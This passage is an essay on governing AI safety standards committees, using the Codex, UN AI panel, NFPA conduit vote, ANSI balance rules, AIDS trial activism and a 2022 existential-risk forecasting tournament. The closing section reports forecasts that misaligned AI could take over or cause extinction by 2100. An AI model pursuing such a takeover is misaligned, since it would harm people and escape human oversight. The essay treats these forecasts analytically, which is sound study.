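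Wearne's order of business is still worth copying. It let a country say it accepted the measurement but rejected the standard, which an ISO member can't easily do when its no vote needs a technical reason. But it gave the policy reasons no more weight. Baby Milk Action, a campaign group, complained that the 2022 debate had tried to ignore the wider environmental and animal welfare issues. These could count only in the ballot, where governments could vote on any grounds.

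Such fights are rare. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2012) warned that the link to trade law was pushing Codex towards majority voting and damaging its legitimacy. But in 2023 every decision on standards, including more than 400 pesticide limits, passed by consensus except the one on zilpaterol. When governments broadly want the same thing, they seem happy to follow the experts.

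### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies whose division of labour resembles the one at Codex. The table draws on UN News (2026); an article by Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington; UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*; and Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026).

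| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year | Discuss international cooperation and share best practices |
| Members | 40 people from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, serving in a personal capacity | All governments, plus other interested groups |
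| Selection | The General Assembly appoints them for three years | Open to every government, with two ambassadors as co-chairs |
| Policy | "Strictly scientific, non-political" | Can discuss policy but does not make binding rules |
| Output by December 2026 | A preliminary report, with a fuller one due in 2027 | One two-day meeting and a summary by its co-chairs |

Generalists sit on the scientific side of this arrangement. One co-chair is Yoshua Bengio, who also helped to write the EU's code of practice. The other is Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Ressa called the members "40 scientists from 37 countries", using the word "scientists" loosely. This mix of members suits a report whose seven subjects include human rights, child safety and the economy as well as AI science. It would be much less suited to a narrower question, such as whether a method for controlling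 AI agents works.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Some of its findings are facts, such as that the US has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

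Ressa said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports. This makes the report hard to dismiss, but the panel itself identified a drawback. By the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises it. If a quarter of the panel thought a catastrophe fairly likely and the rest thought it very unlikely, a report limited to consensus might leave the subject out, although a government would want to know about the split. The panel could publish the range of its members' estimates with their reasons, and keep the consensus rule for statements of fact.

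Despite its "non-political" mandate, the panel gave some policy advice in its report, urging governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* quotes the panel as finding that "common standards are needed" to keep AI safe, transparent and accountable. This could be read as a scientific claim about what happens without common standards, but a government could accept that claim and still prefer its own rules because it cares more about speed or independence. The panel would have done better to report what common standards are likely to achieve and let governments decide whether they are needed. It did this well when it stated that most countries lack expertise, since any minister can see what might follow from that.

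Separating assessment from decision-making was not enough to make the US, the most important government, take part willingly. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't have to repeat any government's position. But the US has three-quarters of the computing power and can ignore the panel without disputing its science.

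The bigger difference from Codex is in the second body, the Dialogue, which opened in Geneva five days after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The summary covers themes such as closing the gaps between countries, protecting children and human rights, and cooperating internationally. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcomed the Dialogue as a rare opportunity when there are fewer places for such cooperation.

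Advocacy groups probably found it easier to be heard at the Dialogue than at Codex, partly because there was less to win. The Codex Commission had to decide whether 10 micrograms was acceptable, and one side lost by two votes, while the Dialogue did not have to set any limits. The UN panel also has no regulator waiting for its findings, unlike the EU's scientific panel.

The UN had an earlier model for scientific assessment in the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and 96 experts led by Bengio published the first edition in January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governments chose the subject and nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but the independent experts had the final say over the text. The report summarised the evidence without recommending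 particular policies. It was meant to inform the next summit, in Paris, which also had no power to set a binding limit.

A government that agrees with the UN panel that common standards are needed must therefore propose them elsewhere, most likely at ISO and IEC, where a single working group would draft both the measurement method and the limit.

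## The 1980 fire code vote and the American balance rules

A company can add votes just before a ballot if an association lets individuals join and vote, but not at Codex or ISO, where delegates vote on behalf of countries. In 1980, steel companies added votes this way to keep a plastic product out of an American safety code. The fullest account is the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

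The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private organisation that then had more than 31,500 members, from industry, trade unions, universities, insurers, medicine, fire services and government. It publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. A lawyer told the Court that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 with amendments. Private laboratories normally wouldn't certify a product that didn't meet it, and many insurers wouldn't cover a building that didn't comply.

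The code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubing, called conduit. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, proposed that the code also allow plastic conduit. Carlon said its conduit bent more easily, cost less to install and was less likely to short-circuit. But there was some scientific evidence that plastic conduit might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

One of NFPA's technical panels first rejected the plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979. Such panels included manufacturers, the electrical workers' union, contractors, utilities, testing laboratories, and users such as builders and hospitals, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The panel's decision still needed approval by a simple majority at NFPA's annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

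Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members. Together they recruited 230 people. Allied signed up 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel interests paid more than $100,000 for memberships and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents, and none spoke.

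The plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, 70% of the other members supported it (390 to 164). Carlon appealed to NFPA's board, which refused to change the result because the steel group had circumvented the association's rules without breaking them. NFPA allowed plastic conduit in buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code, and in all buildings in 1987.

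### What the Supreme Court decided

Carlon's parent company sued under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The jury found that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe, and that it had not broken any of NFPA's rules. But the jury also found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the Act triples.

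The trial judge threw out the verdict. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case about railway companies that campaigned for laws against truckers, competitors may jointly lobby a government for a law that hurts their rivals. The judge thought the same protection applied to lobbying NFPA, since so many states copied its code that it was close enough to a legislature. An appeal court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 1988 by seven votes to two.

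The main reasons in Justice Brennan's opinion are that no government had given NFPA official authority and that some of the people who made its decisions stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. Competitors who agree on a product standard are in effect agreeing not to sell or buy certain products. Antitrust law tolerates this because good standards can help competition, but only if safeguards stop members with an economic interest from biasing the process. Allied couldn't defend itself just by showing that it had followed NFPA's rules, because those rules might lack such safeguards.

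The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that Allied had no *Noerr* immunity for harm that the code caused in the market on its own, as opposed to harm from states adopting it as law. It did not rule that packing a meeting is always illegal. Allied remained free to lobby those states, run a publicity campaign, or present accurate scientific evidence to NFPA.

Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, objected that people who help to write safety codes could now face antitrust suits. The oral argument shows why this worried some of the justices. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Justice Scalia asked whether it would have been a subversion if Allied had only phoned existing members and urged them to attend. Carlon's lawyer thought it probably would not have been. Chief Justice Rehnquist asked how many recruits would be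 too many. The lawyer replied that if Allied had brought ten people, and could show that it normally brought five, there would probably have been no lawsuit. A company planning for a meeting would want to know where the limit falls between ten and 230.

Scalia also suggested that competitors' greed could do some good, because competitors have the strongest motive to find out whether a new product is dangerous. AI developers have the same motive to look for flaws in each other's models, and a standards committee should want to hear what they find. This is a reason to let rivals present evidence, but the steel group's 230 voters presented none.

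### Packed meetings and captured panels

One could conclude from the NFPA vote that technical questions should stay with the technical panel. The panel had heard the evidence and changed its mind. Voters who knew almost nothing about conduit then overturned its decision. They may have been right about the fire risk, since NFPA itself limited plastic conduit to low buildings in 1984, but their votes added no information about it.

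An earlier case suggests the opposite conclusion. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for what some of its commercial members had done in its name. Carlon's lawyer said that a couple of competitors had put out a false interpretation of the society's code, which made a rival's product impossible to sell. At least 45 states had adopted that code. A few well-placed insiders were able to misuse the engineers' code, whereas the steel companies had needed 230 people and over $100,000 to win a vote at an open meeting. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission cited *Hydrolevel* to warn that standards bodies give their "less altruistic" members a chance to harm their employers' competitors.

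A standards body can best guard against a packed meeting by giving the decision to a small group whose members know the subject, and against a captured panel by letting a larger group review its work. NFPA sensibly had both a panel and a meeting, but it did not limit how much of the meeting one interest could fill.

Antitrust law may not protect an AI standards body against every kind of packing, either. The holding covers an "economically interested party" that helps decide a standard in an association of market participants. If a campaign group asked 230 volunteers to join an AI standards association and vote to ban some type of model, the volunteers would gain no sales from the ban. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished Allied from civil rights activists who had boycotted white merchants, partly because the activists did not stand to profit from less competition. A developer that lost the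 vote might therefore have a weak case, even though the volunteers' effect on the technical decision would be just as bad. To prevent this, the association would need its own rules that apply to everyone.

### The American rules as they stand

Organisations must follow the balance rules in ANSI's *Essential Requirements* to have a document approved as an American National Standard. The current edition dates from January 2025, and ANSI (2026) asked its accredited organisations to confirm by 9 March that they comply with it. NIST applies the latest edition to the national standards that its Information Technology Laboratory develops.

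These rules give the vote to a "consensus body", a committee with a known membership. Participation must be open to everyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers. The committee may not require voting members to join an organisation, or unreasonably restrict votes to people with technical qualifications. When it votes at a meeting, absent members must get a chance to vote before or afterwards, so a group gains less by sending many people to the meeting.

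ANSI has separate rules on dominance and balance. The dominance rule bars any interest category, individual or organisation from using superior leverage, strength or representation to exclude fair consideration of other views. A developer with only two seats on a committee could therefore dominate it if the developer also supplied the chair, the secretariat and the only computers capable of running the tests. But nobody has to check for dominance unless someone complains in writing.

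Balance concerns the share of members in each category. ANSI says that "historically" no category has more than one-third of the members of a committee dealing with safety, or a majority of any other committee. This is less strict than the name it is often called by, the one-third rule, suggests, because the process "should" be balanced, whereas it "shall not" be dominated. A committee that misses the one-third mark must reach out to under-represented groups, unless ANSI has approved a different formula. Nothing in the rules on balance voids the committee's standard if nobody responds.

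Standards developers copy this combination into their own rules. AARST, which writes radon standards, forbids dominance outright in its *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), for example, but says only that no category "should" have more than one-third of a standards committee. The softer wording is practical, because if only two consumer groups in the country can spare someone for a committee, a strict limit would force the committee to shrink or stop work. But a developer could also use the shortage as an excuse for an unbalanced committee, especially if it hasn't offered to pay anyone's travel costs.

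When members lose a vote, most committees must answer their objections in writing and report any that remain unresolved to ANSI's Board of Standards Review. Anyone with a direct and material interest can also ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of every member, which is much of what campaigners could not get from the EU's JTC 21. Without this information, an outsider would struggle to show that one interest had dominated a committee.

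The right to appeal is more useful when the rules are broad. Carlon could appeal too, but it lost because no rule forbade what the steel companies did. Its lawyer told the Court that everyone at NFPA understood a commercial interest shouldn't dominate a meeting. A written ban on dominance would have given the board grounds to overturn the vote in 1980, and could have avoided seven years of litigation.

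The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) sets out how federal agencies should take part in private standard-setting and use the results. According to *OMB Finalizes OMB A-119 Guidance* (2016), a statement by the building-code developer ICC, the circular has guided agencies since the early 1980s toward using private standards that meet their needs instead of writing their own. Congress put the circular's basic requirements into law in 1995. Walls & Ceilings' *Alternatives to LEED* lists openness, balanced representation, due process and appeals among the minimum conditions for a private body. Due process covers adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, full access to other participants' objections and an impartial way to resolve disagreements.

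A federal AI regulator that wanted to adopt a private testing standard would therefore have reason to ask how the standard's authors voted. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, might fall short on due process and appeals.

### A committee of 24

If a 24-member committee were writing an AI safety standard, a one-third limit would allow no category more than eight seats. In ANSI's example of a voting rule, more than half of the members must return a ballot, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. Abstentions count towards the first requirement but not the second.

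| In favour | Against | Abstaining or absent | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 66.7% | Passes |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 65.2% | Fails |
| 9 | 4 | 11 | 69.2% | Passes |

A category with eight seats can block a standard that all the other members want only if at least one supporter abstains. This matters for conflict-of-interest rules because an evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer may properly decide not to vote. If that evaluator is one of the 16 supporters, the developers can then block the standard. The committee could avoid this by appointing substitutes who vote when a member steps aside.

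The last row shows that, with low turnout, one category could need only one vote from outside it to pass a standard. Thirteen ballots are enough for a valid vote, nine of them can pass the standard, and eight of those nine could come from the same category. Absent members must have a chance to vote, but they may have stopped reading the drafts after the second year. Advocacy groups with one part-time staff member are the most likely to drop out, so paying for their time may protect balance more than giving them another seat.

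The one-third limit also doesn't stop groups from voting together. If AI developers and companies that buy AI have eight seats each, their 16 votes can pass a standard that every consumer group, trade union and academic on the committee opposes. Business customers often want more testing than developers do, but both may prefer that someone else pays when an AI system injures a member of the public. An alliance of consumer, labour and other campaign groups with 16 seats could likewise outvote everyone else.

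If the committee's work isn't safety-related, the limit is much looser, and one category may hold 12 seats. Those 12 members can block any proposal and need only four more votes to pass one. Someone must therefore decide whether a standard on, say, discrimination in hiring software is about safety. A developer has reason to say it isn't, since that could give developers four more seats.

### Where an AI evaluator would sit

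ANSI's three basic categories are producer, user and general interest. Producers would include companies that develop AI models, and users would include hospitals and banks that buy them. Evaluators don't clearly belong to any of the three, particularly if developers pay for their audits.

A paid evaluator could be called a producer because it depends on developers' fees, although strict requirements would also bring it more work. If a developer also pays for the evaluator's seat, ANSI's rule on sponsors would normally make the evaluator a producer. A firm that pays for its own seat and earns its income from audit fees is harder to classify, because its main business is testing and ANSI's rules on disclosing a member's funding don't automatically treat its customers' interests as its own.

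It makes some sense to classify evaluators as users, because they will use the standard every day. But unlike a hospital, they don't have to live with an AI system that works badly. Each evaluator in the user category also takes a place that might have gone to a hospital.

The general interest category fits evaluators worst, because it is only for people who fit no other category, and a committee can create a separate one for testing laboratories. An evaluator who depends on developers' fees has a business interest in the standard, however independent they may be.

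Suppose the 24 members are six developers, four evaluators whom developers pay, four business users, four consumer representatives, three trade unionists and three academics in the general interest category.

| The four evaluators count as | Producers | Users | General interest | Testing laboratories | Within the one-third limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Users | 6 | 8 | 3 | 0 | Yes, just |
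| General interest | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Testing laboratories | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

The committee has the same members in every row. Ten of them have income from developers, and they can block any standard by voting together, since nine votes against are enough when everyone votes. Yet the committee breaks the limit only if the evaluators count as producers, so whoever chooses the categories can make it look balanced without changing its members. ANSI forbids creating a category to avoid the balance requirements, but a testing category also has a legitimate purpose, so it would be hard to prove that a committee had created one to avoid the requirements.

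A better solution would be to give evaluators their own category and add a second limit: developers and people who get a substantial part of their income from developers could together hold no more than eight of the 24 seats. The committee above has ten such members, so it would have to replace at least two. It could keep its testing expertise by replacing them with evaluators who take no money from developers, which is mostly true of METR. The committee would have to define "substantial", and 10% of income might be a reasonable starting point. A separate category would also limit evaluators to eight seats, which is useful because they have an interest in making tests compulsory.

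Advocacy groups are easier to place because ANSI lists consumers, labour and the "directly affected public" as possible categories. Generalists fit less easily, since the right to take part belongs to people with a direct and material interest. A columnist or forecaster with no stake in the result may be valuable for that reason, but has a weaker claim to a seat than a company that sells chatbots. The committee could still invite one to give evidence.

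Even a perfectly balanced committee may not know how to test a model. ANSI's categories sort members by their interests, and its balance rules do little to ensure that members understand the subject, apart from a preference for users with technical knowledge. The same 24 people would also vote on everything, from how many times to repeat a test to how much risk is acceptable. One-third limits make sense for decisions about acceptable risk, where each group is defending its own interests. For technical decisions such as how many times to repeat a test, a panel of evaluators could make a recommendation that the full committee could send back only with written technical reasons. The 230 people with walkie-talkies in the 1980 vote would have had difficulty meeting that requirement.

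## AIDS activists in the design of clinical trials

Unlike the steel companies' recruits, who had votes but knew almost nothing about conduit, American AIDS activists started a few years later with no votes. Some of them learned enough about clinical trials to change how the government ran them. The sociologist Steven Epstein's article *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) and book *Impure Science* (1996) describe how they did it. Epstein admits that he sympathizes strongly with the activists, but he also interviewed the researchers and officials they fought against, and he reports where the activists changed their minds.

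Two federal agencies mattered most. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug can go on sale. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) paid for a national network of AIDS drug trials, mostly at university hospitals.

### From the street to the committee room

On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 demonstrators gathered at the FDA's headquarters. Some lay on the ground with mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200 people. The protest group ACT UP had also written a 35-page handbook on how the agency approved drugs. When a few activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they set aside most of their demands and concentrated on a handful.

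Few of the activists had any scientific training. Mark Harrington, who wrote film scripts, stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and read it about ten times before it began to make sense. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but he came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor.

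Susan Ellenberg, the chief biostatistician for NIAID's AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in June 1989. She disagreed with much of it but kept finding sensible points, so she showed it to a working group of government statisticians and then invited activists to join their meetings.

The doctors who ran the trials were less welcoming. In May 1990 about 1,000 people protested at the National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent body, and police arrested 82. After a campaign of about a year, NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, made the researchers open all their meetings. Twenty-two community representatives each got a regular seat on one of the network's committees, including the executive committee that decided which trials to fund. By 1995 activists were full voting members of such committees.

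### Four arguments about method

The activists' case began with a trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug. When researchers stopped the trial early, in 1986, 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. This was strong evidence, but it depended on patients dying. Some participants had tried to improve their chances by sharing pills, or by opening the capsules to taste whether the powder was bitter like AZT or sweet like the placebo.

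Cheating of this kind can ruin a trial. Suppose 30% of patients on a placebo would fall ill, compared with 15% of those on the drug. If a third of the placebo group secretly takes the drug, that group's rate falls to 25%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10, so the researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it reliably. Blood tests suggested little cheating in the AZT trials, but a design that patients hated was still a scientific problem as well as an ethical one.

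Martin Delaney, who ran a treatment information group called Project Inform, used this point to argue for wider access to experimental drugs. Officials feared that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. Delaney replied that people with no other source would lie to get into a trial and cheat once enrolled. In 1989 Fauci accepted the argument and backed a "parallel track", which gave promising drugs to patients who could not take part in the trials.

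The activists also challenged the rules on who could enter trials. Researchers preferred patients who were alike, because differences between patients can hide a drug's effect. But researchers at one New York site screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found only three who qualified. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, agreed with the activists that the rules were too strict. Patients with abnormal laboratory results would be taking the drug after approval, so doctors needed to know whether they could tolerate it. The trials also underrepresented Black and Latino patients, who made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the government network.

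A third argument concerned trials that barred participants from taking drugs to prevent a type of pneumonia that often killed people with AIDS. Byar saw no statistical need for this, because random assignment should make the use of other medicines similar in each group at the start. Meanwhile, NIAID took more than a year to begin recruiting for its trials of one preventive drug, aerosolised pentamidine. Groups of local doctors and patients in San Francisco and New York ran their own trials, and the FDA approved the drug in 1989 based on their data.

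The statisticians changed the activists' minds about placebos. ACT UP had wanted placebo trials declared unethical. Byar argued that they were sometimes the quickest way to a useful answer, and therefore in patients' interest. AZT had shown no effect on infections for the first six weeks of its trial, and Richman thought that without a placebo group, doctors would probably have discarded it as toxic and useless. By 1991 Jim Eigo of ACT UP, who had once seen no need for any placebos, accepted them for short trials that could settle an important question.

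In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that supported much of what the activists wanted. Byar and other statisticians asked for more flexible entry rules and for patients' organisations to help plan trials. Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher in the government network, wrote that nobody in a trial should go without treatment for the infections that AIDS brings. Fauci had already told the *Washington Post* that much of the activists' criticism was "absolutely valid". Decades later, in the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he recalled that the old, rigid approach was ill-suited to HIV and that the activists knew it.

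The activists showed which rules were driving patients away and pressured researchers into using methods they already knew about. The activists had not invented most of these methods. Many were routine in cancer research, and Ellenberg said the statisticians had wanted much the same things.

### Faster approval and what it cost

The fourth argument was about how to tell whether a drug works. Waiting to see who dies is reliable but slow, so activists wanted the FDA to use a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The obvious candidate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. But a drug might improve the marker without helping the patient. Researchers had recently found that certain heart drugs improved the usual markers but tripled the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest.

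In February 1991 the FDA's advisory committee unanimously accepted CD4 counts as a marker for drugs of the same type as AZT. The agency approved ddI that year. In 1992 it approved a similar drug, ddC, for use with AZT, on condition that the manufacturer do further studies. By then, a longer trial had confirmed that ddI helped patients. The next two results, both from 1993, were much worse.

| Trial | Comparison | CD4 counts | Patients' health |
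|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde (Britain, Ireland and France) | AZT at once, or only after symptoms appear | Higher with AZT at once | 92% alive after three years with AZT at once, 93% with the delay |
| ACTG 155 (United States) | AZT and ddC together, or either alone | Higher with both | 39% became seriously ill or died with both, 42% with AZT and 43% with ddC, not a significant difference |

In Concorde, 282 of the 872 patients who were supposed to wait for symptoms started AZT early, which could have hidden a benefit. But both trials suggested that a drug could raise CD4 counts without keeping people alive any longer, so the activists had put too much faith in the marker.

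That doesn't prove the activists were wrong to want early approval. David Barr of ACT UP said in 1991 that the decision might be a mistake, but that the alternative was no treatment. Scientists can study whether CD4 counts predict survival, but how much doubt a dying person may accept is a policy question. People with AIDS had an unusually good claim to answer it because they would be harmed both by approving a drug that didn't work and by delaying one that did. By contrast, an AI developer that releases a model on weak evidence mostly puts other people at risk.

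The results divided the activists. The Treatment Action Group, which Harrington and others had formed in New York, called for trials of up to 5,000 people to test both the next drugs and a newer marker, the amount of virus in the blood. San Francisco groups prioritized quick access to drugs. One of their members believed the New Yorkers had begun to think like scientists and were losing sight of patients who needed an option now.

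### Who spoke for the patients

The Treatment Action Group had come out of a split in ACT UP. Gilbert Elbaz, who studied the New York chapter, distinguished its "lay expert" members from its "lay lay" members. The lay experts, mostly white, well-educated men, could meet officials routinely, while members of the chapter's Women's Caucus had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting. When some women proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials, Harrington could not believe that fellow activists wanted to give up the seats they had fought for. The core of his committee soon left to form the Treatment Action Group, and chapters in San Francisco, Chicago and Portland also broke up.

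Even the successful activists were unsure whom they represented. Michelle Roland, who later trained as a doctor, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Donald Abrams, a gay AIDS researcher, asked what right the activists had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too.

Members of the Women's Caucus, most of them white, attacked a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical and "bad science", partly because it seemed to put fetuses ahead of women. Several African-American women helping to run the trial denounced the activists. The trial went ahead, and in 1994 NIAID announced that AZT had cut the share of babies born with HIV from more than a quarter to 8%. It was reasonable to ask what the trial offered the women themselves, but if the protesters had been able to veto it, many more children might have been infected.

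### Should advocates stay out of scientific questions?

The activists had standing for three reasons. They knew from experience what patients would put up with. They had studied the field enough to follow technical arguments and sometimes win them. They also had some control over whether trials could happen, because researchers needed patients to enrol and follow the rules, and patients listened to the activists. This gave them a lot of influence, though they could not order anyone to join or leave a trial. *Disentangling Public Participation In Science and Biomedicine*, a review of such movements, describes them as wanting influence over decisions more than direct control.

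The case is good evidence against barring advocates from scientific questions altogether. Such a ban would have shut out people whom Collins and Evans count as experts despite their lack of formal credentials. Researchers would have heard less about why patients were avoiding or undermining their trials, and the statisticians would have lost their most effective allies.

The AIDS case is much weaker evidence for giving advocates a vote on every scientific question. Activists were wrong about placebos at first and too confident about CD4 counts, and some opposed one of the most useful trials of the period. In each case they needed scientists who were free to disagree with them. The movement was also unusually successful and had many educated members, and nobody can rerun the trials without it to measure its effect.

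It also matters when advocates get involved. *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research*, an article about a later project seeking a cure for HIV, says that researchers have often almost finished designing a trial before they discuss it with the community. By then it is too late to ask whether the trial is answering the right question.

### What AI advocacy groups bring

AI advocacy groups have these advantages to different degrees. Epstein's study is about medicine, so this judgement is based on the kind of work each group does.

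Consumer groups gain experience by handling complaints, which can show them how people actually use a product. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot about medicine in complete sentences, while a frightened parent might type only half a question. Some groups have also studied the field, and EU funding lets ANEC place experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. But consumer groups have little control over testing, because an evaluator can run 100,000 prompts without consulting any consumers. They have more bargaining power when a study needs volunteers or real conversations, which they could collect with users' permission.

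Trade unions probably come closest to the AIDS activists' position when an employer tests AI at work. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic tool needs its nurses to use it as instructed and report its mistakes. If the nurses expect to lose their jobs because of the results, they may work around the tool or keep quiet about errors, and the data will be as unreliable as those from a drug trial whose participants share pills. A union can negotiate terms that make honest reporting safe. Its members also know which tasks the job description leaves out. But this position gives a union no special insight into whether a model can help make a weapon, and no power over tests in a developer's laboratory.

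Groups worried about catastrophic risk are in nearly the opposite position. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so their practical knowledge must come from smaller incidents and from members who have built or tested models. Their members' labour is the only thing they can withhold that a laboratory test needs. They also claim to speak for everyone, including people not yet born, which is even harder to check than a claim to speak for patients. Their main strength is study, and some members understand the technical questions very well. When such a group says a test for loss of control is too easy, a committee can ask it to propose a harder one, and evaluators can run both on the same model.

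## Testing specialists and generalists on forecasts

Evaluators can test a disputed claim about what a model can do today, but not one about what AI will have done by 2100, so a committee that worries about long-term risk has to rely on forecasts and decide whose to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and generalists to estimate the same risks and try to persuade each other. It published the results in a report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, and summarised them in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

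### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in earlier tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project picked the first superforecasters from more than 3,000 ordinary citizens, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017).

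Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 80 experts mostly worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, so only some specialised in AI, and they did not necessarily test models. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

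The specialists were also an unusual sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about catastrophic risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A different sample of AI experts might have been much less worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many highly skilled AI experts knew little about basic safety concepts, and that those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people seek the arguments out. Either way, the expert estimate depends on how many safety researchers the organisers invite.

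*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate worked. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only specialists, and each superforecaster group later merged with a specialist group. Everyone then submitted individual forecasts again. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

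A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The AI figures in the table come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, except the specialists' 12%, which comes from You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
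|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Their disagreement about AI was not mainly over how soon powerful AI would arrive. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match general human abilities by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

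Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, but one initially said 21.9%. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of skilled generalist forecasters with a strong record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe happened before sufficiently advanced AI existed. That question differs from the tournament's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a committee that invited Samotsvety would have heard generalists express much more concern about AI than the median superforecaster did.

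### Why hardly anyone moved

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence to support what they already believe, and do so more freely when the outcome won't be known soon enough to prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants would be. These findings concern only one side, however, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

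Several participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Others, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast.

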